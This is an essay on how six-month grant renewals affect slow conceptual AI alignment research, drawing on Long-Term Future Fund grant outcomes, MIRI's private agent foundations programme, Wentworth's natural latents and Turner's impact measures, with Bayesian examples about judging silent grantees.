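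AI models can already do some of this reading. When Lorell's repaired theorem appeared, one reader had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write programs to look for counterexamples. The programs found none, though the reader said they hadn't checked the code. Wentworth and Lorell had also used a language model while proving a related result. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so a theorist may no longer need to wait eight weeks for someone to find that a proof is broken. Deciding whether a theorem captures what people meant by a "concept" is a different task, and specialists can disagree about it even when the proof is sound, as they did over Lorell's choice of measure.

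### Explaining a frame

Wentworth's guide compares alignment research to the study of light before Newton. According to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, writers on optics could take no common beliefs for granted, so each felt forced to rebuild the subject from scratch. They wrote to answer rival schools as much as to explain nature. Wentworth thinks alignment researchers also lack shared frames, and can't develop them until they explain their own to each other.

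A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* made the related argument that forums can make early thinking a group effort, because people can share ideas before they have anything a journal would publish. The commenter contrasted this with Einstein, who did much of his early thinking alone.

A common vocabulary is the benefit that depends most on publishing, since a private notebook can't give a field one. But explanation has limits. In 2021 researchers at MIRI published long dialogues with people who disagreed with them about alignment. A participant in the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts* said that the effort to resolve such disagreements had led many readers to update their views but hadn't really changed the minds of the people arguing. Shah had spent around six months in total on such debates and thought the main problem was finding approaches that would make progress.

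### Taking a position in public

The dialogues may have changed so few participants' minds because people find it harder to abandon a view once they have defended it in public. But they might have been just as stubborn in private. Karnofsky writes most drafts alone and still has to resist the temptation to stick to a failing hypothesis.

Wentworth and Lorell are an exception. They posted updates as they checked the criticism and thanked the critics, and Lorell opened the follow-up post by saying they had been wrong. A decisive counterexample probably made the error easier to admit. When critics object to a whole research direction, the author can nearly always find a reply, and nobody can run a program to settle the matter.

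Writers can make a claim easier to back away from by labelling the post as provisional. *No, You Need to Write Clearer* suggests putting "Half-Baked Idea" at the start of the title so that readers don't immediately reject the idea. A researcher might hesitate to use that label if a grantmaker will read the post before deciding on a renewal.

Writing for a funder creates a further problem, because an application is supposed to persuade. Wentworth warns in his guide that justifying a strategy after choosing it doesn't make it more correct. The reasoning that matters is what led the researcher to choose the strategy or stick with it. Benson-Tilsen tells researchers to notice when they are secretly hoping an idea is good because it would bring recognition or funding.

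Persuasive writing can still help someone think. Karnofsky's method requires arguing hard for a conclusion and also arguing against it, but few grantees would include the arguments against their conclusions in a renewal application. They could write those arguments privately, but the funder would then deserve little credit for any improvement in their thinking.

### What a deadline contributes

None of these benefits strictly requires a deadline. To notice a gap, a researcher has to try to explain the idea, which they can often do in conversation or by thinking through the steps. They do need to write down definitions that must keep the same meaning from month to month, and long proofs, because hardly anyone can hold all the steps in their head, but they don't need to publish either. Finding errors the author has overlooked usually takes a competent reader, or increasingly an AI model, but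 a private draft is enough for that, and only shared frames need a public audience.

The case for deadlines is therefore mostly about motivation. Some people will put off the unpleasant work of writing until someone expects to see it, and a grantee working alone may have no one expecting it. That seems plausible, but the experiments on explaining measured the effects of explanation, not of due dates. Regular writing is central to Karnofsky's method, but he can rarely predict when a project will be finished, so a fixed deadline suits the method poorly.

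Six months between renewals is also an odd interval for this purpose. If writing exposes gaps, a theorist should write every week or two, before building on a mistake. Someone who writes only when a grant is ending gets the benefit twice a year, when admitting a gap would hurt them most. Readers may also need longer to find an error than the renewal schedule allows. A grantee applying for renewal in September 2025 on the strength of Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem would have reported it in good faith as a success, a few weeks before anyone showed that it was false.

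Sending a draft to one capable colleague every two weeks would probably improve a theorist's thinking more than writing a polished report every six months. A funder could pay for that colleague's time as easily on a two-year grant as on a six-month one.

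## What write-ups tell a funder about unproductive work

Regular write-ups are also supposed to let funders stop unproductive work early. To do this, a funder has to tell slow progress from no progress. After six months, a theorist who is close to a useful definition and one who is making no progress may both have published nothing.

### What happened to 23 early grants

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what became of the projects that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere excluded five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, leaving 23 worth $803,650.

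Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone, and hoped to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation for 20% of the effort. In the discussion that followed, Sempere said the test was whether a grantee had achieved the grant's stated purpose, or something similarly valuable after a change of plan. The purpose wasn't always clear, and Sempere sometimes couldn't follow the fund managers' reasons for making a grant. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the length of each write-up depended on how much time the managers had.

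| How the project turned out | Number of grants | Total money | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell somewhat short | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Too little public information to judge | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Some grants were easy to assess. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 over the next two years. Sempere judged the grant more successful than expected, while admitting that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow was harder for a non-Russian to judge, so Sempere relied largely on its organiser's account.

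Sempere found very little information about six grants, which accounted for 36% of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to think these projects had failed, but learned after following up on some of them that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand.

The LTFF's success rate therefore depends heavily on how we count the silent grants. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six silent grantees had also met expectations, the figure would be 74%. A funder who counted silence as failure would have arrived at 48%, which Sempere's follow-up suggests is too low.

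Readers disagreed about whether these results were good. Sempere was a little disappointed but thought they might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter thought so many successes meant it was taking too little. Another pointed out that the table would look the same even if a single grant accounted for 99% of the value. The table has no category for an enormous success, which is a serious limitation for a fund that practises hits-based giving.

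The review also contains little about theorists in particular. It covers conferences, videos and community projects as well as research, and Sempere kept the individual assessments private to avoid embarrassing people who had taken reasonable risks. Sempere did write that individuals pursuing research had mostly done well, and that the unsuccessful ones seemed to have had less well-defined plans. But Sempere suspected that the apparent difference in plans might be hindsight, since a failed plan can look vague afterwards.

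A reader of the LTFF's August 2019 report observed that most of the people the fund had supported for independent AI safety research that year had almost no online presence. Another was sceptical of anyone doing private research who had not already produced good alignment work, because nobody else could build on that research. A third replied that people who attended private research retreats were, on average, better than those who posted about AI safety on LessWrong. If the third reader was right, a lack of posts was weak evidence against a researcher even before the grant began.

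### Silence after six months and after two years

Some invented numbers show how much a funder can learn from silence. Suppose one grantee in five is productive, meaning that they will do something valuable if they have enough time. After six months, 60% of the productive grantees and 90% of the unproductive ones have published nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent grantee is productive is:

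(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.84 ≈ 14%

The funder put the chance at 20% before seeing any results, so six months of silence has changed its estimate by only six percentage points. Silence is weak evidence because most grantees are silent after six months, whether or not they are productive.

Suppose the funder stops funding every grantee who publishes nothing. Out of 100 grantees, it drops 72 of the 80 who are unproductive, which saves a lot of money, but it also drops 12 of the 20 who are productive. Of the 16 it renews, half are unproductive but happened to publish something.

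A lack of write-ups is more informative after two years, when most productive grantees should have something to show. Suppose only 20% of productive grantees still have no write-ups by then, compared with 85% of unproductive ones.

| | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a silent grantee is productive | 14% | 6% |
| Chance that a grantee who has published is productive | 50% | 57% |
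| Unproductive grantees stopped, if the funder stops everyone silent | 90% | 85% |
| Productive grantees stopped under the same rule | 60% | 20% |

Waiting makes the rule slightly worse at catching failures but much less harmful to successes. It also costs eighteen more months of funding for everyone who would otherwise have had to stop.

The figures are meant to describe slow conceptual work, and real grantees as a group are probably more visible. Sempere found very little information about 26% of the LTFF's grants, whereas under these assumptions 72% of grantees would still be silent after two years. With quicker kinds of work, silence after six months would be a worse sign. For example, if only 20% of productive grantees were silent at that point, a silent grantee would already have only about a 5% chance of being productive.

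A funder can also ask grantees what they have been doing, which would probably identify some of the people Sempere's search missed. Someone with a finished but unpublished paper can send it. Asking is less helpful when a theorist has only a growing suspicion that the usual definitions share a mistake, because a stuck theorist might say much the same thing. The funder may then need a specialist to read the theorist's notes.

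A good plan can make such conversations more useful. In its principles for hits-based giving, Coefficient Giving accepts that successes are rare and hard to predict, and it doesn't require conventional evidence that a project will work, but it does demand a clear strategy and goals. A theorist could list three definitions to test and state what would count against each. If all three had failed after six months, the funder could check whether the failures were real and whether they suggested a fourth attempt. Such a plan would be much harder to write for someone still working out what the question is.

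### Limited time and other applicants

A fall from 20% to 14% may still be a good reason to end a grant, because a funder with a fixed budget has to compare the silent grantee with the next applicant, who in this example has a 20% chance of being productive.

Suppose each grantee costs $50,000 every six months. Funding all 84 silent grantees for another eighteen months would cost $12.6 million, and 12 of them would be productive. For the same money, the funder could support 63 new people for two years, of whom about 13 would be productive. The new people are more likely to be productive, but they need funding for longer because they are starting from scratch, so the two options are nearly equal. If only 15% of the new people were productive, that would be about nine, and the funder should keep funding the silent grantees.

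The case for stopping early is therefore strongest when many good applicants are waiting. It is much weaker when the funder has money to spare, as many did before 2023, or when the best people already have grants. Keeping the 12 silent but productive researchers could also be much better if they are working on harder and more important problems than most applicants.

Funders are also short of time. The LTFF's figures for the sixteen months to April 2023 imply that its few part-time managers considered about 870 applications, or more than 50 a month. Spending two days on one theorist's notes would have meant neglecting several other applicants.

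Larger budgets alone don't solve this problem. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who hires grantmakers at Coefficient Giving wrote that the generalist roles often suit people straight out of university, and that several such hires had directed a great deal of money within eighteen months. Few of them could tell whether a stalled proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics deserved another year of funding, though they may be very good at judging organisations and people.

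Grantmakers may also have better uses for their time than studying past grantees. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) advises them to work out which projects should exist and make them happen, instead of just evaluating the applications they receive. A grantmaker who can find a project ten times as good as the usual ones loses a lot by spending a week deciding whether to renew one uncertain grant.

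But the shortage of time is also a reason to make grants longer. Ryan Carey points out in *ryancarey's shortform* that evaluators would spend less time reviewing applications if grants lasted two to five years. Funding a researcher for two years takes four decisions with six-month grants and only one with a two-year grant. Four brief reviews may also be worse than a single careful one, because none of them leaves enough time to understand the work.

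Early reviews limit how much a funder can lose to people who mainly want an easy income. A guest manager of the LTFF explained that the fund often offered people about six months to try alignment research and paid them less than industry would, basically to prevent grift. The fund could then continue supporting them if they seemed to be doing well. This is a reasonable way to treat a stranger, but it is less necessary for a theorist the funder has known for years.

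Stopping can also be good for the grantee. Someone who spends five years on a hopeless question loses a large part of their career, and a refusal after one year might save them the other four. The refusal would help more if the funder explained why it thought the work was hopeless. Without reasons, it could just as easily discourage someone whose work was going well.

### Mistakes that funders don't see

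A funder that keeps renewing a hopeless project will probably realize its mistake eventually, because the project will never produce anything. If the funder stops a promising project, the researcher is likely to take a job, and nobody will learn what the project would have achieved. Funders therefore see many more projects that they funded for too long than projects that they stopped too soon, even if they make both mistakes equally often.

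This could make funders less patient over time. In the example, a funder that stopped funding everyone who was silent after six months could see that eight of the 16 people it renewed were productive, and might reasonably be pleased with a 50% success rate. It would not know about the 12 productive people it had stopped funding unless it checked on them years later, and by then many of them would have done nothing on the original question because they had no money to continue.

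*Turning risk appetite into impact* describes a more patient funder, Warren Weaver, who ran science funding at the Rockefeller Foundation. He put almost all his money into a field that had no name until he called it "molecular biology" in 1938. The work produced fairly little in its early years, and the essay argues that most people who tried something similar today would become impatient or frightened, or lose their jobs, before it succeeded.

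This is a good example of what can be lost by stopping early, but people rarely write essays about funders who waited and got nothing. Weaver was also backing a whole field, so some projects could fail without ending the programme. A funder with one theorist working on one question doesn't have that protection. It might get some by backing 20 theorists and judging them as a group, since a few early successes would show that the approach had promise even if most of the group published nothing.

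### Whether past grants were a fair test

Funders can also look at how similar grants have turned out. One LessWrong user argued that thousands of talented young safety researchers lack only money, and that grantmakers should give it to them without asking many questions. Jeremy Gillen, who helped find the counterexample to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, disagreed, writing that grantmakers had already tried this many times and that no field-changing research had come of it yet (*All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*).

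Gillen called the choice a bandit problem. Gilbert (2024) explains in *Experiments Inspired by Slot Machines Promise Bigger Research Payoffs* that the name comes from a gambler deciding which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. Each play costs money but reveals something about that machine's odds of paying out. If one machine has paid nothing after many plays, the gambler should become more willing to try the others.

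Gillen didn't think the evidence was strong. Gillen saw the lack of breakthroughs as only a small reason to change course, because grantmakers had always known that success was unlikely. Gillen favoured a higher bar for early-career grants over ending them, and also thought more applicants were now grifters. Gillen felt bad about making the argument, having benefited a lot from early-career funding.

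Another invented example shows why the update should be small. Suppose a funder has made 200 early-career grants and none has led to a breakthrough. If one grant in 50 produced a breakthrough on average, the chance of seeing none would be under 2%, so the funder could be fairly sure the true rate was lower. But if the rate were one in 500, the chance would be 67%. At $50,000 per grant, that rate would still mean one breakthrough for every $25 million, which might be a bargain. The lack of breakthroughs can therefore be strong evidence against a high success rate without showing that the grants are a bad investment.

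Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that most of the attempts had been poor tests. Gillen had mainly been thinking of grants for learning new skills, changing careers or continuing research after the MATS training programme. Gillen had no statistics but had met many recipients. Benson-Tilsen thought such grants fell far short of what talented newcomers would need to find new insights about alignment.

Benson-Tilsen complained that funders prefer constructive proposals to good criticism. When researchers have a huge number of possible approaches and little idea which will work, an argument that rules out half of them may be worth more than one new guess. Benson-Tilsen also wanted experienced alignment researchers to judge newcomers more by how their thinking developed over at least a year and less by whether they had a finished agenda. Newcomers would have at least two years for initial exploration,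 with less pressure to produce output. Benson-Tilsen admitted to guessing about what funders did in private, and some may already have been doing parts of this.

Gillen agreed that such a programme would be worth running but considered it different from what funders had already tried. That seems right, because a six-month grant to learn machine learning can succeed completely without producing any new theory. The results of a hundred such grants are therefore weak evidence of what a patient programme for theorists would achieve.

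Such grants may have served their own purpose fairly well. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum spent about 20 minutes looking up roughly 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF, and judged that at least 14 were doing work clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or catastrophic risks. The commenter couldn't quickly work out what the other four were doing, which is the same problem Sempere had.

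A weakness of Benson-Tilsen's reply is that if critics can dismiss every disappointing group of grants as a poor test, funders can never learn that an approach doesn't work. Someone who proposes a more patient programme should say in advance what results would count against it, and when. Benson-Tilsen was not very optimistic about the results either, and thought most of the money would do more good if funders spent it on delaying advanced AI and making people wiser and more intelligent.

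### Material written to win a grant

Funders get much of their information from people who want their money. Habryka discounted the productivity coach Lynette Bye's testimonials because they were all positive. Suppose one coach has 100 satisfied clients and another has 60 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied. Both can publish 60 positive testimonials, so the testimonials don't help a funder choose between them.

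Habryka was also cautious because few of the testimonials explained in detail how Bye had helped, and most had a similar structure. He suspected that Bye had collected them to get a grant, and that the wording of the questions had discouraged both very negative and very positive answers. He still recommended the grant, partly because Bye was so organised that she would probably have noticed if the coaching weren't working.

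Progress reports can mislead in the same way. A theorist who has tried eight ideas may describe the two that still look promising and leave out the six that failed. Everything in the report could be true, and the funder would still not know how the work was going. An account of the failures might be the most useful part, since it would show whether the theorist was learning from them. But a grantee who expects the reader to skim the report and count successes has good reason to omit them.

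The questions on application forms can make this worse. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, Elizabeth Van Nostrand (2023) complained that the LTFF and Lightspeed Grants both asked applicants what impact their project would have on the world. Van Nostrand felt this called for a grand story about reducing the risk of human extinction. The actual projects were much narrower, such as testing vegans in effective altruism for nutritional problems.

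A grand story also makes it harder to judge the work later. Sempere compared each project with its stated purpose, which is fair if applicants describe their aims honestly. But if two theorists did the same work, one who had promised to clarify one definition might pass this test, while one who had promised to make AI safe would fail. The second theorist might also have been more likely to get the grant.

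Funders can become too suspicious of polished applications, since some good researchers write well. But polish takes time, and some people are better at it than others. *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* argues that grants go to people who have already met "the signaling cost of looking fundable". It raises concern about people who could do good work but have never thought of themselves as researchers or written a proposal.

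In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Benson-Tilsen argued that many of the best opportunities are with little-known applicants, whom funders understand least and who can therefore most easily game the process. To make the signal more useful, Benson-Tilsen suggested asking such applicants for "proof of novel work", such as a detailed and insightful write-up or a useful side project that nobody else was doing. This should favour people who have already thought seriously about the problem, but it also requires them to do some of the work before anyone pays them.

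### AI-written applications and posts

AI models have made polished writing much easier to produce. Nieman Reports' *What I Learned From Reading 1,334 Grant Applications* describes a journalism grant programme that ran all its applications through an AI detector. In over 200 applications (at least 15%), the detector classified more than half of the text as AI-generated. According to the article, these applications had little point because nobody had chosen the words to explain a plan. The article also advises other programmes to expect AI-written applications and to publish clear rules about them.

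AI detectors make mistakes, so some of those applicants may not have used AI. Using AI is also not a sign of a bad project. A mathematician who writes poorly in English might use a model to explain a good idea, which would make the application easier to assess. AI safety funders have said little publicly about how they treat AI-written applications or posts, though they presumably receive many of both.

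Unproductive grantees can now easily produce something that looks like progress, which is a problem for renewal decisions. In the earlier example, 40% of productive grantees published something within six months, compared with 10% of unproductive ones. A post therefore raised the chance that its author was productive from 20% to 50%. If AI models allowed unproductive grantees to publish as often as productive ones, the chance would stay at 20% whether or not someone had published.

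Publishing could even become a bad sign. Suppose 70% of unproductive grantees used AI to write a post before their renewal, while productive ones published at the same rate as before. A grantee who had published would then have about a 13% chance of being productive, compared with 33% for one who hadn't. A funder that still renewed people for having posts would be choosing the group less likely to be productive.

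This is an extreme case, because it assumes the funder only checks whether a post exists. A specialist who reads the post carefully may see that it has no new idea. But careful reading takes time, and funders have more text to read because of AI. The change most weakens the quick review that was supposed to make frequent renewals practical.

Benson-Tilsen's proof of novel work is also less reliable than it used to be. A detailed write-up once meant the applicant had probably spent weeks on the subject, but a model can now produce one in minutes. Even a correct new theorem may be weaker evidence about the person who submits it, since a model might have found the proof. The theorem is still useful if it answers a good question, so a funder may learn more by asking why the grantee chose that question and what they would have concluded if the proof had failed.

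## What slow conceptual programmes have produced, and whether they merit protection

The case against short grants depends on the slow research they prevent being worth more than the quick research they encourage. Nobody can inspect work that never happened, but a few conceptual programmes continued for years, and their records give some idea of what such work produces. Three examples are John Wentworth's study of natural abstractions, the mathematical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Alexander Turner's attempts to measure an AI system's side effects.

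### Natural abstractions on short grants

When Wentworth applied for $35,000 in early 2021, four of the six managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who assessed it, liked the project but would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't liked it. Hubinger thought researchers who had already done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they felt free to pursue ideas other people didn't find exciting.

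Later that year Hubinger recommended another $50,000 for six months of research not tied to a particular project. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained in *December 2021* that the LTFF passed this grant to a private funder because such open-ended work might have gone beyond what a charity could support. The LTFF also gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka knew little about Eziz but wanted more people to work with Wentworth.

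Wentworth's version of tenure was weak because it lasted only six months. Newcomers also couldn't get it. In the same round as the $35,000 grant, Hubinger was very excited by Marc-Everin Carauleanu's proposal to study how altruism evolved in humans, but none of the managers knew much about Carauleanu. Hubinger called the grant speculative, and it helped that Carauleanu had asked for only $2,491.

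Wentworth wanted to know why very different minds might end up with the same concepts. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) gives a standard example, a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so even a superintelligent observer soon loses track of individual molecules. After that, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box help with predictions, so a human, an alien and an AI system would all have to use these quantities.

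Natural latents attempt to describe such concepts mathematically. A latent is something that people don't observe directly but that helps explain what they do observe. It is natural if it accounts for everything that separate parts of a system have in common, and if an observer can work it out from any one part. The energy of the gas is an example, because measurements at different times, or in different parts of the box, all give roughly the same value. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions but use different concepts internally. It proves that one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into the other's if it meets these conditions.

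Wentworth spent most of his time in 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, two to three years after the first of these grants. By the end of 2025 he thought they were arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the problem. He was looking for the next foothold and didn't know what it would be. Short grants can evidently sustain an agenda this long when funders already trust the researcher and have plenty of posts to read.

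The theory's value is much less clear. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory of concepts, which was therefore too simple and "probably basically useless". The commenter, who had studied how human language divides up the world, favoured generalising slowly from many particular words, but admitted that they hadn't followed the research in detail since mid-2024. Few people have followed it that closely, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* puts the whole field at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

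### MIRI's private research

MIRI's funding was much more secure. It spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2023, and at the end of 2024 it still had enough in reserve for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). Its researchers could spend years on a problem without wondering whether a grantmaker would keep paying their salaries.

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. One of the best-known results is logical induction, which describes how a reasoner could, in principle, give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that no one has proved yet. People often say that such a claim is "probably" true, but ordinary probability theory has trouble with this because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from their beliefs.

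Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, acknowledged in MIRI's *2018 Update* that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and said they weren't supposed to. He was excited because somebody could now write down such a theory, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He also found such progress hard to publish, partly because it usually sounds obvious once stated. Funders would have seen no practical applications, and to judge the work as deconfusion they would have had to rely heavily on the researchers' own sense of progress.

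Scott Garrabrant took over predicting how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five research areas, and published the forecast that March in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). But in November MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them.

One reason was that a better understanding of how to aim an AI system might also help someone build a more powerful one. Soares compared two earlier advances. Interval arithmetic puts limits on the rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster, so publishing a safety idea like that would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI didn't know in advance which of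 the two its ideas would resemble.

Privacy was also meant to help people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and reported that they could brainstorm more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares thought that explaining half-finished ideas to the public took too much time, and that worrying about how the work would look took up more attention than people realised. He expected privacy to have substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would get less feedback and find it harder to recruit, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth supporting. MIRI had previously thought these drawbacks too great. It accepted them partly because money had become less of a constraint, whereas an independent grantee with four months of funding left could hardly accept them.

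The private research mostly belonged to a programme that MIRI began in 2017, building on work from about two years earlier. It aimed to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than today's machine learning. In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that it had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus, partly because it was moving too slowly compared with AI in general. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

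MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million that year, more than two-thirds of the donations MIRI listed. The researchers ended the programme themselves, without being forced to by a funder, after a year when many of them lived and worked together in the countryside. They said this had shortened their feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction. Frequent criticism from colleagues may have made them reconsider their work, which is what defenders of short grants want renewals to do.

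Privacy made the failure much less useful to everyone else. If MIRI had published the work, other theorists could have looked for the flaw or avoided the same approach. Some staff still hoped to rescue parts of it, but outsiders couldn't judge their chances. MIRI's favourite public work of 2020 came from other projects. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when every hypothesis being considered may be false. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research, so these results don't show that the private work was worse.

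MIRI then scaled back its alignment research, and in 2023 it turned mainly to policy and public communication. In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) said the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. One staff member, identified as Lisa, disagreed with the new priorities and thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term.

### Turner's side effects research

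Alexander Turner's work took a long time overall but produced results along the way. He studied impact measures, formulas for how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Developers might use one to penalise a system for its side effects. Turner received the first of his three $30,000 grants from the LTFF in April 2019, when he was a PhD student.

Habryka recommended the 2019 grant even though he thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the main problems of alignment. He was impressed that Turner had taught himself the relevant mathematics from textbooks, reviewed those books in public and started proposing solutions long before finishing his studies. But Habryka said he would probably not have recommended the grant without the support of other alignment researchers.

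By 2020 Habryka was still sceptical but much more open to the approach. Turner had written a long and unusually clear series of posts about it, and several researchers had told Habryka that the work had affected their thinking. The fund barely investigated the 2021 application because it had studied the previous two so carefully. Renewals seem to have worked well here, since the funder learned from what Turner wrote and looked less closely as its trust grew. However, Turner had a doctoral programme to fall back on and had already made new contributions before the first grant.

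### Comparing the records

| Programme | Funding | Publication | Time to a result | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's natural abstractions | Short grants in 2021 and later | Frequent posts | Two to three years to natural latents | A few researchers have extended the theory |
| MIRI's agent foundations | An institute's budget | Papers and posts | Logical induction within five years | More theory, but no use in ordinary machine learning |
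| MIRI's 2017 programme | An institute's budget | Mostly private | Largely failed by the end of 2020 | Unknown outside MIRI |
| Turner's impact measures | Three $30,000 grants during a PhD | Frequent, carefully explained posts | New ideas before the first grant | Changed how some alignment researchers think |

None of these programmes has produced a method that would make a highly capable AI system safe. The three that published produced ideas that other theorists could use, which is roughly the aim of deconfusion. The private programme had the most freedom from outside pressure but has the fewest visible results, so security alone is not enough to produce them.

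We can't conclude much more than this, because the cases are few and we know about them because they became prominent. A theorist who lost a grant in 2021 and took a job in software would not be in the table, however good the abandoned idea was. Wentworth and Turner also wrote quickly and well, so their success is weak evidence about people who can't turn partial progress into posts. MIRI didn't depend on six-month renewals, so its failure isn't evidence that renewals are harmless.

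The groups running these programmes also judged their own work by different standards. MIRI wanted a solution in time to prevent a catastrophe, and by that standard it was just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives. MIRI was therefore not endorsing quick experiments when it gave its verdict on the 2017 programme.

Others thought it was too early to give up on theory. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form their own line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. If each attempt had a 1 in 20 chance of success, there would be a 46% chance that 15 independent attempts all failed. The commenter also argued that conceptual progress often looks like someone "doing some weird thing over there" until a finished work convinces everyone, as happened with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. That may be right, but it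 doesn't help a funder much, because most people doing something weird will not produce work like theirs.

### Whether theory has time to matter

MIRI's leaders gave up partly because they thought powerful AI might arrive before the theory was ready. David Manheim, who has had several LTFF grants, thinks it is premature to abandon mathematical safety research for this reason. He points out that theorists identified many of the problems that machine learning researchers now study. For example, Turner's 2019 grant was partly for work on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that accepts correction. MIRI counts early descriptions of that problem among its contributions. This is good evidence that theory can be useful before it is complete, though describing such a problem is much easier than solving it.

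Manheim also argues that there may be more time than people expect, since governments could slow AI development. Even if developers aligned systems about as capable as people, the same methods might fail on much more capable ones, so a theory that arrived too late for the first systems could still be useful for later ones.

He also argued that money was no longer the main constraint on safety work with language models, and that many people who could contribute to the mathematics would be less suited to machine learning. The claim about money looked weaker after 2023, when funders had to turn away applicants they considered promising. But theorists still cost little to fund, and a mathematician who loses a grant won't necessarily become a good experimentalist.

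Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that it is worth making as much partial progress as possible, even on questions that would take people decades. Human researchers may have no hope of finishing a theory before AI systems can do research themselves, but those systems could finish it for them. The better people already understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI towards it. An incomplete theory gives them something specific to ask for, whereas without one they would have to rely more on the AI system's own judgement.

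Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, thought that short timelines still reduced the value of slow conceptual work by about a factor of ten. The commenter argued that theory took time away from work on current systems and policy, and that half-finished theories might point AI systems in the wrong direction. Theorists also had an obvious motive to believe that their work would remain relevant, in the commenter's view.

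Even a discount that large doesn't settle the matter. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers both how likely each scenario is and how much good an action would do in it. Suppose a theory project is worth 100 if powerful AI is decades away but only 10 if it comes soon, and a quick safety experiment is worth 30 either way. The theory project is then the better choice if the chance of having decades is above about 22%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why two people could accept the same discount and fund different things.

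Nikola Jurkovic accepted that AI systems might take over the research but doubted that they would take over every line of it. The leaders of AI companies, or the AI systems they defer to, would have to choose a direction, and they would probably ignore any they didn't respect. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should focus on building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. An independent theorist would then face the same pressure as in grant renewal, but from an AI company's leaders instead of a grantmaker.

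Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because companies compete closely and sell access to models nearly as good as their best, which outsiders can use for whatever they like. He thought the important thing was to learn to use them well. But Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could speed it up. Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop selling their best models altogether, for example if the models became too useful for cyberattacks.

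Theorists may have an alternative to working alone or persuading an AI company. In *Sequent* (2026), Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced a large nonprofit that will combine theory, experiments and automation. They describe its research as a set of bets, all of which could fail.

### What AI has changed for formal work

Much of this argument was speculative in April 2025. A year later, mathematicians were using AI to do in a day what once took them weeks or months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems whose main results nobody had improved for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI hadn't said how often it had spent that much without finding a solution.

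That September, 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, credited a long research programme with making the result possible. This is a good example of what Nesov had in mind, since AI finished work that people had spent years preparing. It also fits Jurkovic's warning, because the problem's prestige gave OpenAI a strong reason to choose it, and few conjectures in alignment are as prestigious.

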